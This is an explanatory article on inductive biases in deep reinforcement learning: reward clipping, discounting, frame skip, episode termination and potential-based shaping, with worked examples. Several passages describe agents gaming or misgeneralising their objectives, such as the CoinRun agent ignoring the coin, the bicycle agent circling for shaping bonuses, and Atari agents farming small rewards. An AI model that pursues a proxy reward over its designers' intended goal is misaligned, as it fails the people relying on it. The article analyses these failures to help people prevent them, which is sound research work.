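# Inductive biases in deep reinforcement learning that shape an agent's objective and its interface with the environment

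## What a reinforcement learning agent is told to optimise, and where designers build in choices

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Deep reinforcement learning adds neural networks, which let the agent learn from inputs as large as the pixels of a video game. It has produced programs that play Atari games, Go and poker at or above the level of strong human players, and companies use it to train robots and language models.

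Besides supplying a reward and a learning algorithm, designers make many choices before training starts, such as how large a reward may be, how much a late reward counts, how often the agent acts, what it observes, and when an attempt ends. Most of these choices are meant to make learning faster or more stable. Some also change which behaviour earns the most reward, so an agent can master its training task and still do badly at the task its designers care about.

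### The basic terms, in a corridor with two prizes

Suppose an agent starts on square 3 of a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9. It observes the number of its square and has two actions, left and right. Square 0 holds a coin worth 1 point, and square 9 holds a chest worth 10. Taking either prize ends the attempt, which is called an episode, and every other move earns nothing.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action given what the agent has observed. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

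G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, an agent that always goes right reaches the chest on its sixth move, for a return of 0.99⁵ × 10, or about 9.51. Going left reaches the coin on the third move, for a return of 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98. As a rule of thumb, rewards matter to a discounting agent up to about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. This effective horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.9.

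The agent does not know these returns in advance, so many algorithms learn a value function, an estimate of the return the agent can expect from each state (here, each square). For an agent that goes right, square 8 has a value of 10, square 7 a value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and so on down the corridor. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and an algorithm can use that relation to correct its estimates after every single move:

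V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has entered, r the reward for the move, and α the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Updating one estimate with another, instead of waiting for the full return, is called bootstrapping. Once the agent has learned that square 8 is worth 10, a single step from 7 to 8 moves the estimate for square 7 towards 9.9. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bootstrapping can become unstable when a neural network supplies the estimates, because the network's errors feed back into its own training. The corrections also grow with the rewards, so if the prizes were worth a thousand times as much, the same learning rate would produce corrections a thousand times as large.

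Three algorithms recur in research on built-in choices. Deep Q-learning (DQN, for "deep Q-network") trains a network to estimate the return of every available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains both a policy and a value function, and makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the value function predicted. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also adjusts a policy directly, but limits how much each update can change it.

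### Three objectives that can come apart

The evaluation objective is the quantity by which people judge the finished agent. In the corridor, it is the number of points. For Atari games, it is the undiscounted score over an episode, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

The training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many current agents "do not directly optimize the true objective that they are evaluated against". For example, if the designer of the corridor clips rewards, limiting each one to the range from −1 to 1, the chest counts for as much as the coin in the training objective.

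| Training objective | Return for going left | Return for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points, no discount | 1 | 10 |
| Raw points, γ = 0.99 | 0.98 | 9.51 |
| Clipped rewards, no discount | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped rewards, γ = 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With discounting alone, the chest is still worth far more than the coin, and with clipping alone the two are worth the same. The coin is worth slightly more only when both are applied. An agent that learned this combined objective perfectly would score 1 point out of a possible 10, and more training would not raise its score.

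Researchers disagree about whether the discount factor, γ, belongs to the problem or to the agent. François-Lavet and colleagues include it in the task, so the goal is by definition to maximise the discounted return. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, leaves it out of the task, so a policy is optimal only relative to some choice of γ. Castro's convention fits Atari better because researchers compare undiscounted scores. Castro recommends that papers report one γ for training and another for evaluation.

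The learned objective is the goal that the trained agent's behaviour pursues, and only tests in changed conditions can reveal it. For example, the corridor agent might see a picture of the corridor instead of a square number, and train on raw points with the chest always at the right-hand end. "Go to the chest" and "go right" would then earn the same points, so the training score could not distinguish them. If the prizes were swapped after training, an agent that had learned "go right" would walk to the coin.

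In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call the reward used in training the "intended objective" and the reward the agent appears to optimise the "behavioural objective".

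Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires it. In one of their experiments, the reward was correct, but a routine design choice, the length of an episode, affected which objective the agent learned. In a grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned nothing but gave protection. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes had good reason to gather shields. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

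Even the evaluation objective may be a poor stand-in for what people want. Machado and colleagues note that in some Atari games an agent can raise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. More generally, rewards may be unable to express some goals. Much of the field works from the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising a cumulative reward can express any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites an analysis by Bowling and colleagues in which this holds only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires every pair of outcomes to be ranked, which rules out values that people regard as incomparable. Design choices such as clipping and discounting add a further gap, between the score people have chosen and the quantity the agent trains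 on.

### Inductive bias: two families and two sources

An inductive bias is anything that designers build into a learning system before training and that favours some solutions over others. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training data. He argued that consistency alone can never settle the choice, because many generalisations fit the same data. The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) accepts this argument but notes that a learner with a bias can still do worse than one that does not generalise at all, because at least one of the generalisations that fit the data gets every new case wrong.

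Whether a bias helps therefore depends on the problem. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain that a bias usually makes a model less flexible but lets it learn from fewer examples, and that performance suffers when the bias does not match the problem. Convolutional networks, which are standard for images, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. This works well for natural images, where nearby pixels tend to vary together and the same patterns can appear anywhere.

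Reward clipping changes how policies are scored, whereas a convolutional layer only makes some policies easier to learn than others. In the corridor example, clipping helped make a worse policy optimal under the training objective, so even unlimited experience would reinforce the error rather than correct it.

Hessel, van Hasselt, Modayil and Silver (2019) sort the common biases of deep reinforcement learning into two groups. Reward clipping and discounting shape the agent's objective. Repeating each action a fixed number of times, or processing images before the agent receives them, shapes the agent-environment interface, which is the set of rules for what the agent observes, which actions it has, how often it acts and when an episode ends. The groups overlap somewhat. Ending an episode early looks like a change to the interface, but it also removes all later rewards from the return, and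 Hessel and colleagues discuss it alongside discounting.

They also distinguish two sources of bias, domain knowledge and pretuned settings. Domain knowledge is what designers know about the task, such as that objects on an Atari screen flicker. Pretuned settings are numbers that someone chose by trying several and keeping the best. Either source can produce either family of bias. For example, the discount factor shapes the objective and the number of action repeats shapes the interface, but researchers usually choose both by tuning.

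Both sources take effort, and reusing earlier results hides how much. Hessel and colleagues point out that a researcher who copies a learning rate from an earlier paper on the same games may not know how much data or time went into finding it, or how closely it fits those games. A standard Atari run lasts 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Trying three candidate settings once each on 57 games would take about 18 years of play, none of which would appear in the learning curve of a later agent that used the best setting. Even the 2019 study, which was about such habits, set one weight in its training loss to 0.5 without tuning because that value was common in the literature.

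These settings also interact, which makes the problem worse. Hessel and colleagues give the example of action repeats. Changing the number of repeats changes how much time each decision covers, so the same discount factor reaches a different distance ahead. This changes the size of the returns, and with it the right learning rate. A setting that worked in one system may therefore be wrong when copied on its own into another. If a copied system fails on a new task, it is hard to tell whether the learning algorithm is weak or its settings just suit a different task.

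A known precaution is to choose settings on one group of games and test them on another. Machado and colleagues recall that the first Atari benchmark results did this. Later researchers applied the split inconsistently, with some tuning on the whole suite and others for each game separately.

### The DQN recipe for Atari games

Many of these settings come from DQN, whose mature version DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. Later Atari agents took over much of its set-up. DQN played through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program control games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) had used an earlier version to train agents on seven games, with the same network design and settings for all of them. They stressed, fairly, that the network received no game-specific information,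 but the set-up contains a good deal of information about Atari games as a group.

Scores differ greatly between Atari games, so training on raw rewards would also make the size of the network's updates differ greatly. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, but still evaluated agents on the real scores. "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when points are whole numbers. Designers could then use the same learning rate for every game. The drawback, which the 2013 paper acknowledged, was that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Other researchers had preserved the relative sizes of rewards by dividing all rewards in a game by the size of the first one the agent received,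 assuming the first was typical.

The discount factor of 0.99 was meant to simplify learning by focusing the agent on the fairly near future, although the evaluation counted all points equally.

Each action the agent chose lasted for four frames, a practice known as frame skip. Running the console's software forward by one frame takes far less computation than having the network choose an action, so frame skip let the 2013 team play roughly four times as many games. The number of frames is a design choice, and earlier work on the same games had used five. Since the discount applies once per decision, an effective horizon of 100 decisions covers 400 frames, or a little under seven seconds of play.

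Before the agent received the screen, DQN's preprocessing converted it from a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels to a grey image of 84 by 84, which reduced the computation. The 2013 version used square images because its graphics-card code accepted only square inputs. Preprocessing also merged pairs of successive frames, because the console could draw some objects only on every other frame. The slow glow of a 1970s television hid the gap from a human player, but a single frame might lack the object.

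One still image does not show which way a ball is moving. The recipe therefore stacked the last four processed images, spanning about a quarter of a second, into a single observation.

The 2015 system also began each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. This makes it harder for an agent to score well by memorising one long sequence of button presses, which is possible in principle because the console has no source of randomness and every game starts in the same state.

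Many Atari games give the player several lives. The 2015 team ended a training episode whenever the agent lost one, but ran evaluation episodes for the whole game. Ending an episode cuts off all future reward, so the agent has a reason to avoid losing a life. An agent whose episodes end only with the game may be slow to learn that lives matter. Machado and colleagues advise against ending episodes this way, partly because it relies on game-specific information. It is still an option in widely used software, but the defaults differ. Castro reports that it is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on by default in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3. Two researchers who each run "DQN on Atari" with default settings may therefore be training on different objectives without having chosen to.

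### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can show that a change to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and a counterexample as small as the corridor can refute a claim that a type of change is always safe. Both concern what an ideal learner would do. Actual agents fall well short of optimal play, and a training objective that is wrong in theory may still give them a higher score than the correct one because it is easier to learn.

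Replacement experiments test whether a hand-made choice was necessary by swapping a fixed setting for an adaptive component, which sets its own value during training, and comparing scores. The 2019 study did this for four of the Atari choices and mostly found the adaptive versions competitive. But a replacement brings its own biases. The agent in that study could choose how long to repeat an action, but only up to a limit of six that the designers had set.

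Removing a component, as researchers have done with the task-specific design of simulated robot environments (environment shaping), measures what it contributed to one particular system. But the rest of that system may have been tuned with the component in place. For example, removing frame skip from DQN while leaving the discount at 0.99 shrinks the effective horizon from 400 frames to 100, so any fall in the score has at least two possible causes.

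Surveys of practice can show how common a choice is and how people arrive at it, but not how it affects an agent.

Behavioural tests are the most direct evidence of the objective an agent has learned, but their results usually fit more than one objective. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than moving right, and they needed additional experiments to favour "move right".

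Controlled experiments cost too much at full scale, but researchers can compare successive systems instead. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, dropped the Go-specific knowledge built into its predecessor AlphaGo and played better. Successive systems usually differ in several ways, so this comparison shows that the knowledge was unnecessary but not how much of the gain came from dropping it.

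## What theory says about clipping, scaling and shaping rewards

Designers usually change rewards either to keep learning updates at a manageable size or to guide an agent that has not yet found the task's original reward. A change preserves the best policy if that policy still has the highest expected return afterwards. For several common changes, we can determine mathematically when this holds.

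### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the policy with the highest return stays the same. In the corridor, a reward of 100 points for the coin and 1,000 for the chest would still make the chest worth ten times as much as the coin.

Scaling the rewards changes learning because updates grow with the rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) worked out the effect for networks trained by plain gradient descent in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the returns, which is appropriate because that layer's weights need to grow too. Updates to the earlier layers depend on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, both of which grow with the returns. Doubling the rewards therefore eventually quadruples the updates to the earlier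 layers, and a learning rate that worked before may be far too high.

Multiplying rewards by a constant can also change the best policy if the training objective includes more than reward. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, to keep it exploring. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists the reward changes that preserve the best policy for such a combined objective, and multiplication is not among them. For example, if an agent chooses once between actions worth 1 and 2, with an entropy weight of 1, its best policy takes the better action about 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten without changing the entropy weight raises that figure above 99.99%.

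### Clipping rewards

Multiplying rewards by a single constant cannot bring all Atari games to a similar scale. Rewards in Pong never exceed 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. A separate constant for each game would work in principle, but the designer rarely knows the size of the returns before training. Clipping can be used without knowing their size, but it does not preserve the proportions between rewards.

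If every non-zero reward is at least 1 in size, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the number of positive rewards minus the number of negative ones. When there are no negative rewards, it maximises how often it is rewarded.

Suppose an agent in a maze game has time to eat either four pellets worth 10 points each or one ghost worth 200.

| Choice | True points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
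| Four pellets | 40 | 4 |
| One ghost | 200 | 1 |

The ghost is worth five times as much as the four pellets in the real game, but only a quarter as much under the clipped rewards used in training. The two objectives rank the choices differently whenever the agent could eat between 2 and 19 pellets in the time it takes to catch the ghost. Above 20 pellets, the pellets are worth more under both. Dividing every reward by 200 would have kept the right order, with the four pellets worth 0.2 and the ghost worth 1.

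Clipping can also turn a net loss into a net gain, or reverse the ranking of a risky action and a safe one. A sequence of actions that gains 10 points three times and then loses 100 has a true total of −70 but a clipped total of 2. An action with a one-in-five chance of 10 points is worth 2 points on average, more than a certain reward of 1, but after clipping it is worth only 0.2, while the certain reward is still worth 1.

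Clipping is harmless if all rewards already lie between −1 and 1, as in Pong, or if all gains and losses have the same size. When every non-zero reward is 50 or −50, for example, clipping simply divides rewards by 50. With rewards of different sizes, clipping is harmless only if the policy that earns the most clipped reward also earns the most points. This could happen in a game where the large rewards lie at the end of a path lined with small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider the frequency of rewards a good stand-in for score in Atari but do not expect this to hold in other domains. Even in Atari, they found that removing clipping raised scores in some games and lowered them in others.

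### Adding a constant to every reward

In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best, because the agent receives the constant at every step and so collects more of it in longer episodes. In the theory of rational choice, by contrast, adding the same amount once to the value of every outcome doesn't change which outcome an agent prefers.

The table gives the return from square 3 of the corridor, with γ at 0.99, after the designer adds a constant to the reward for every move. The agent can fetch either prize or pace back and forth forever.

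| Added to each move | Go left to the coin | Go right to the chest | Pace forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −10.90 | −13.90 | −400 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 9.51 | 0 |
| +1 | 3.95 | 15.36 | 100 |

With a penalty of 4 per move, the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible, even though that means taking the smaller prize. A bonus of 1 per move makes it best never to end the episode, and so does any bonus above about 0.1, because pacing is then better than fetching the chest.

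The constant is safe if the agent cannot influence how long the episode lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) state in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that all possible courses of events from any given state must have the same length. Tasks that last a fixed number of steps or never end meet this condition, but tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails usually do not.

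### Ending an episode as a hidden reward

When an episode ends, the agent receives no more reward, which is equivalent to moving it to a state where every reward is 0 forever. If the return it could expect from continuing is positive, ending the episode acts as a penalty of that size, and if it is negative, ending acts as a reward. A designer can therefore create a strong incentive by choosing when episodes end, without writing it into the reward function.

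Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step and its episode ends when it falls. A robot that could otherwise walk forever loses future rewards worth 100 by falling if γ is 0.99, but only 10 if γ is 0.9.

Step penalties give an agent an incentive to end the episode sooner, even by failing. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step, the exit is 50 steps away, a pit is 2 steps away, and reaching either one ends the episode. Without discounting, the agent loses 50 points by walking to the exit and 2 by jumping into the pit. The pit would need an extra penalty of more than 48 points for the exit to be the better choice.

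The hidden penalty for losing a life in DQN's training usually grows as the agent improves, because a better agent has more future reward to lose. The penalty may also be larger than the actual loss in score. If a player could reach a higher-scoring part of the game by sacrificing a life, doing so might raise the real score, but the training episode would not include the points earned afterwards.

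Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided some alternative has positive value. If the designer shifts the rewards so that they are all negative, the agent takes such an action as soon as one is available. The agent does not explicitly represent death or its value. Its behaviour changes only because the shift changes every other reward while the reward after death stays fixed at zero.

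The same problem affects reward functions learned from people. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function that gives the preferred clips higher totals. Because both clips in a pair are the same length, adding a constant to every reward raises their totals equally and fits the comparisons just as well. Knox and colleagues point out that the comparisons therefore cannot determine the constant, even though it may decide whether the best policy is to reach the goal or avoid it. In their grid-world experiments with variable-length episodes, the method performed extremely badly unless they corrected for the problem.

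One remedy is to treat the time after an episode as an endless series of steps, each with a reward of 0, and to include those steps when fitting the reward function, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains. Another common practice is to make every episode the same length, so that the agent can't control when an episode ends.

### Imitation rewards that favour surviving or finishing

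Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward for moves with a higher D, so it has an incentive to behave like the expert.

The formula that turns D into a reward also matters. Of two common choices, −log(1 − D) is never negative, so extra steps never lower the return, while log(D) is never positive, so extra steps never raise it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the first favours staying alive and the second favours finishing early, whatever the expert demonstrated.

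They illustrate the problem with a task that has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two sets of behaviour:

- The move from A to B makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.30.
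- The move from B to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48.
- The expert never moves from B to A, so D is 0 and so is the reward.

With base-10 logarithms and γ at 0.99, the detour has a return of about 1.06 and the expert's direct route 0.77. The discriminator correctly identifies the backward move as one the expert would never make. But the lowest reward it can give is zero, and the detour lets the agent collect the reward for moving from A to B twice.

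In an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must avoid falling, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator. It returned 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the demonstrations. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert. On tasks that required a simulated robot arm to finish quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

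A reward that can be positive or negative, log(D) − log(1 − D), does not fully solve the problem. Early in training the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end episodes early.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution was to let the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of using the usual fixed zero. That state can then earn a high reward if the expert finishes quickly. However, every ending leads to the same artificial state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can hinder learning in tasks where only some endings count as success.

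### Shaping rewards with a potential

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent exploring at random may never find it. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but a bonus for progress towards the goal can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

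In Klassen's simplified version, each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, so a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever can earn more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express a guess about how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

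F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions on the way to the goal. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now incurs a penalty of 3. These cancel, so going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before shaping.

The general proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

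[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The return of every policy that starts in s₀ then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of these policies, including which one is best, stays the same.

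Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward can guarantee this. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would need to know something about that task to be sure.

### Why the last potential must be zero

In a task that ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent can reach either in one move from a state with a potential of 0. With γ at 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second, so the best policy switches from the second to the first.

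The solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, even if a time limit cuts the episode short. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) however the episode ends. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in any episode that passes through it without stopping there.

In the corridor, suppose each square's potential is its number, except that both ends have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that goes right earns 1 point for each of its first five moves. On its last move, from square 8 to the chest, it earns 10 points and loses 8, the potential of the square it leaves, for a total return of 7. An agent that goes left loses 1 point on each of its first two moves. On its third, it earns 1 point for the coin and loses 1 for the potential of square 1, for a total return of −2. Both returns are 3 lower than without shaping, because the starting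 square has a potential of 3, so the chest is still worth 9 points more than the coin.

The same rule explains why a constant bonus can be unsafe. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is −100. The potential must be 0 at the end of an episode, so the last move should earn a bonus of 100 instead of 1. In the corridor, this correction would add 100 to the return for the coin, the chest and endless pacing, so the chest would again be the best choice. Müller and Kudenko criticise *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) for overlooking this condition when it treats constant shifts as safe.

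If the potential is zero at the end of every episode and the task's only reward is at the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore argues that it can be worth temporarily giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy, in exchange for more lasting guidance during exploration.

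### What the guarantee leaves open

Even when shaping preserves the best policy, an agent may take a long time to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that keep a separate estimate for each action in each state, potential-based shaping affects learning in the same way as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates.

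A good potential can still fail if it does not suit the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 by 25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential. This is arguably the best guidance possible, because the best actions then have a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, a poor action may turn out better than its estimate, and the agent may keep repeating it. In deep reinforcement learning, designers cannot easily set the initial estimates, because they come from a neural network.

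Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but they can distract it from its task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts these bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small grid environments, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

In robotics, however, most successful projects have used simpler shaping rewards that are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run.

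## What theory says about discounting future rewards

Clipping and shaping change the rewards themselves. Discounting does not, but it too can change which policy is best.

### How long a larger reward is worth waiting for

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait n steps for 10 points. Waiting is better as long as 10γⁿ is greater than 1, which means

n < log 10 / log(1/γ)

The larger reward is worth waiting for if it comes within 229 steps when γ is 0.99, or within 21 steps when γ is 0.9. An agent judged on total points should wait however long it takes, provided the episode lasts that long. Both limits are more than twice the effective horizon, so a large enough reward can still matter well beyond that horizon.

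A higher γ does not always bring the agent closer to the policy with the highest total reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example in which the agent makes a single choice between two actions. Action A earns 1 point immediately, while action B earns nothing at first, then gains 6 points, then loses 8.

| Action | Total points | Return at γ = 0.2 | Return at γ = 0.4 | Return at γ = 0.6 |
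|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.72 |

At γ = 0.2, the gain of 6 is discounted too heavily to make B worthwhile, so the agent should choose A. At 0.4, the gain counts for more and the loss one step later still counts for too little to cancel it, so the agent should choose B, which leaves it with −2 points. At 0.6, the loss counts for enough to make A the better choice again. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, even in a problem with only two policies.

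### When the best policy stops changing

In problems with finitely many states and actions, the switching ends at some discount factor below 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such problem has a policy, now called Blackwell-optimal, that stays optimal for all discount factors from some point up to 1.

The proof treats the value of a state as a function of γ. Under a fixed policy, the state values solve a set of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies has the same form, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points, and the policies' ranking can change only at those points. A finite problem has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, so the ranking changes only finitely many times and stays the same for every γ above the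 last change. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same reasoning divides the range of γ into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy.

As γ rises in the corridor, square 1 is the last square where the best direction changes from left, toward the coin, to right, toward the chest. The coin is one move away and the chest is eight, so going right is better if 10γ⁷ is greater than 1, which means γ is above about 0.72. Above that, the agent should walk to the chest from every square. If the designer also clips the rewards, however, the coin is better from square 3 at every γ below 1, so changing the discount factor can't correct for the clipping.

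Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that some optimal policies at a given γ may not be Blackwell-optimal even when others are, which earlier work often missed. If their example had a third action that earned nothing, then gained 8/3 points, then lost 16/9, its return would be below 1 except at γ = 3/4, where it would be exactly 1. Action A would therefore be optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but an algorithm that solves the problem at exactly 3/4 could return the third action, whose undiscounted total is only 8/9. To guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy, γ must lie above what they call the Blackwell discount factor, the point after which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 in this example.

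A safe γ exists, but it may not be practical to use. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a value that is guaranteed to be high enough for any problem of a given size. For just two states, with no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, their formula gives an effective horizon of about 26 million steps. Most problems need a far shorter horizon than this worst-case guarantee, but some do need very long ones. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) report in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that earlier researchers found problems with n states and random transitions that need a horizon on the order of 2 to the power n/3, which is about a million steps for 60 states.

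Researchers have also used Blackwell optimality to justify discounting in language model training, as in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Why agents judged on total score train with discounting

In many simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and researchers report the undiscounted total reward, but they usually train the agent with a γ of 0.99. At the start of an episode, a reward on the last step then counts for about 0.004% of its undiscounted value. With a γ of 0.999, it would count for about 37%. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) report in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that raising γ in this way rarely works well.

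Raising the discount factor γ may make learning harder for two reasons. First, the return includes random events from further ahead, so the agent needs more experience to estimate it accurately. Second, the differences between actions become small compared with the values themselves. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step forever, and a clumsy action loses it 1 point. With γ at 0.99, the value of its state is 100, so the clumsy action lowers the return by 1%. With γ at 0.999, the value is 1,000 and the loss is only 0.1%. A neural network whose estimates are off by 0.5% could detect the mistake in the first case but not in the second.

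In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on simulated robots with five discount factors for the value function, from 0.95 to 1, and judged them on undiscounted returns. The best discount factor was always below 1, and using 1 usually lowered the score.

Noise did not explain all of this. Zhang and colleagues sampled several actions from the same state and averaged the results, which should make the training targets less noisy. The extra samples had roughly the expected effect with γ at 0.99, but with γ at 1 they made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. They led to states on which the network had not trained, so the drop suggests that its estimates generalised poorly when it had to predict all future rewards without discounting.

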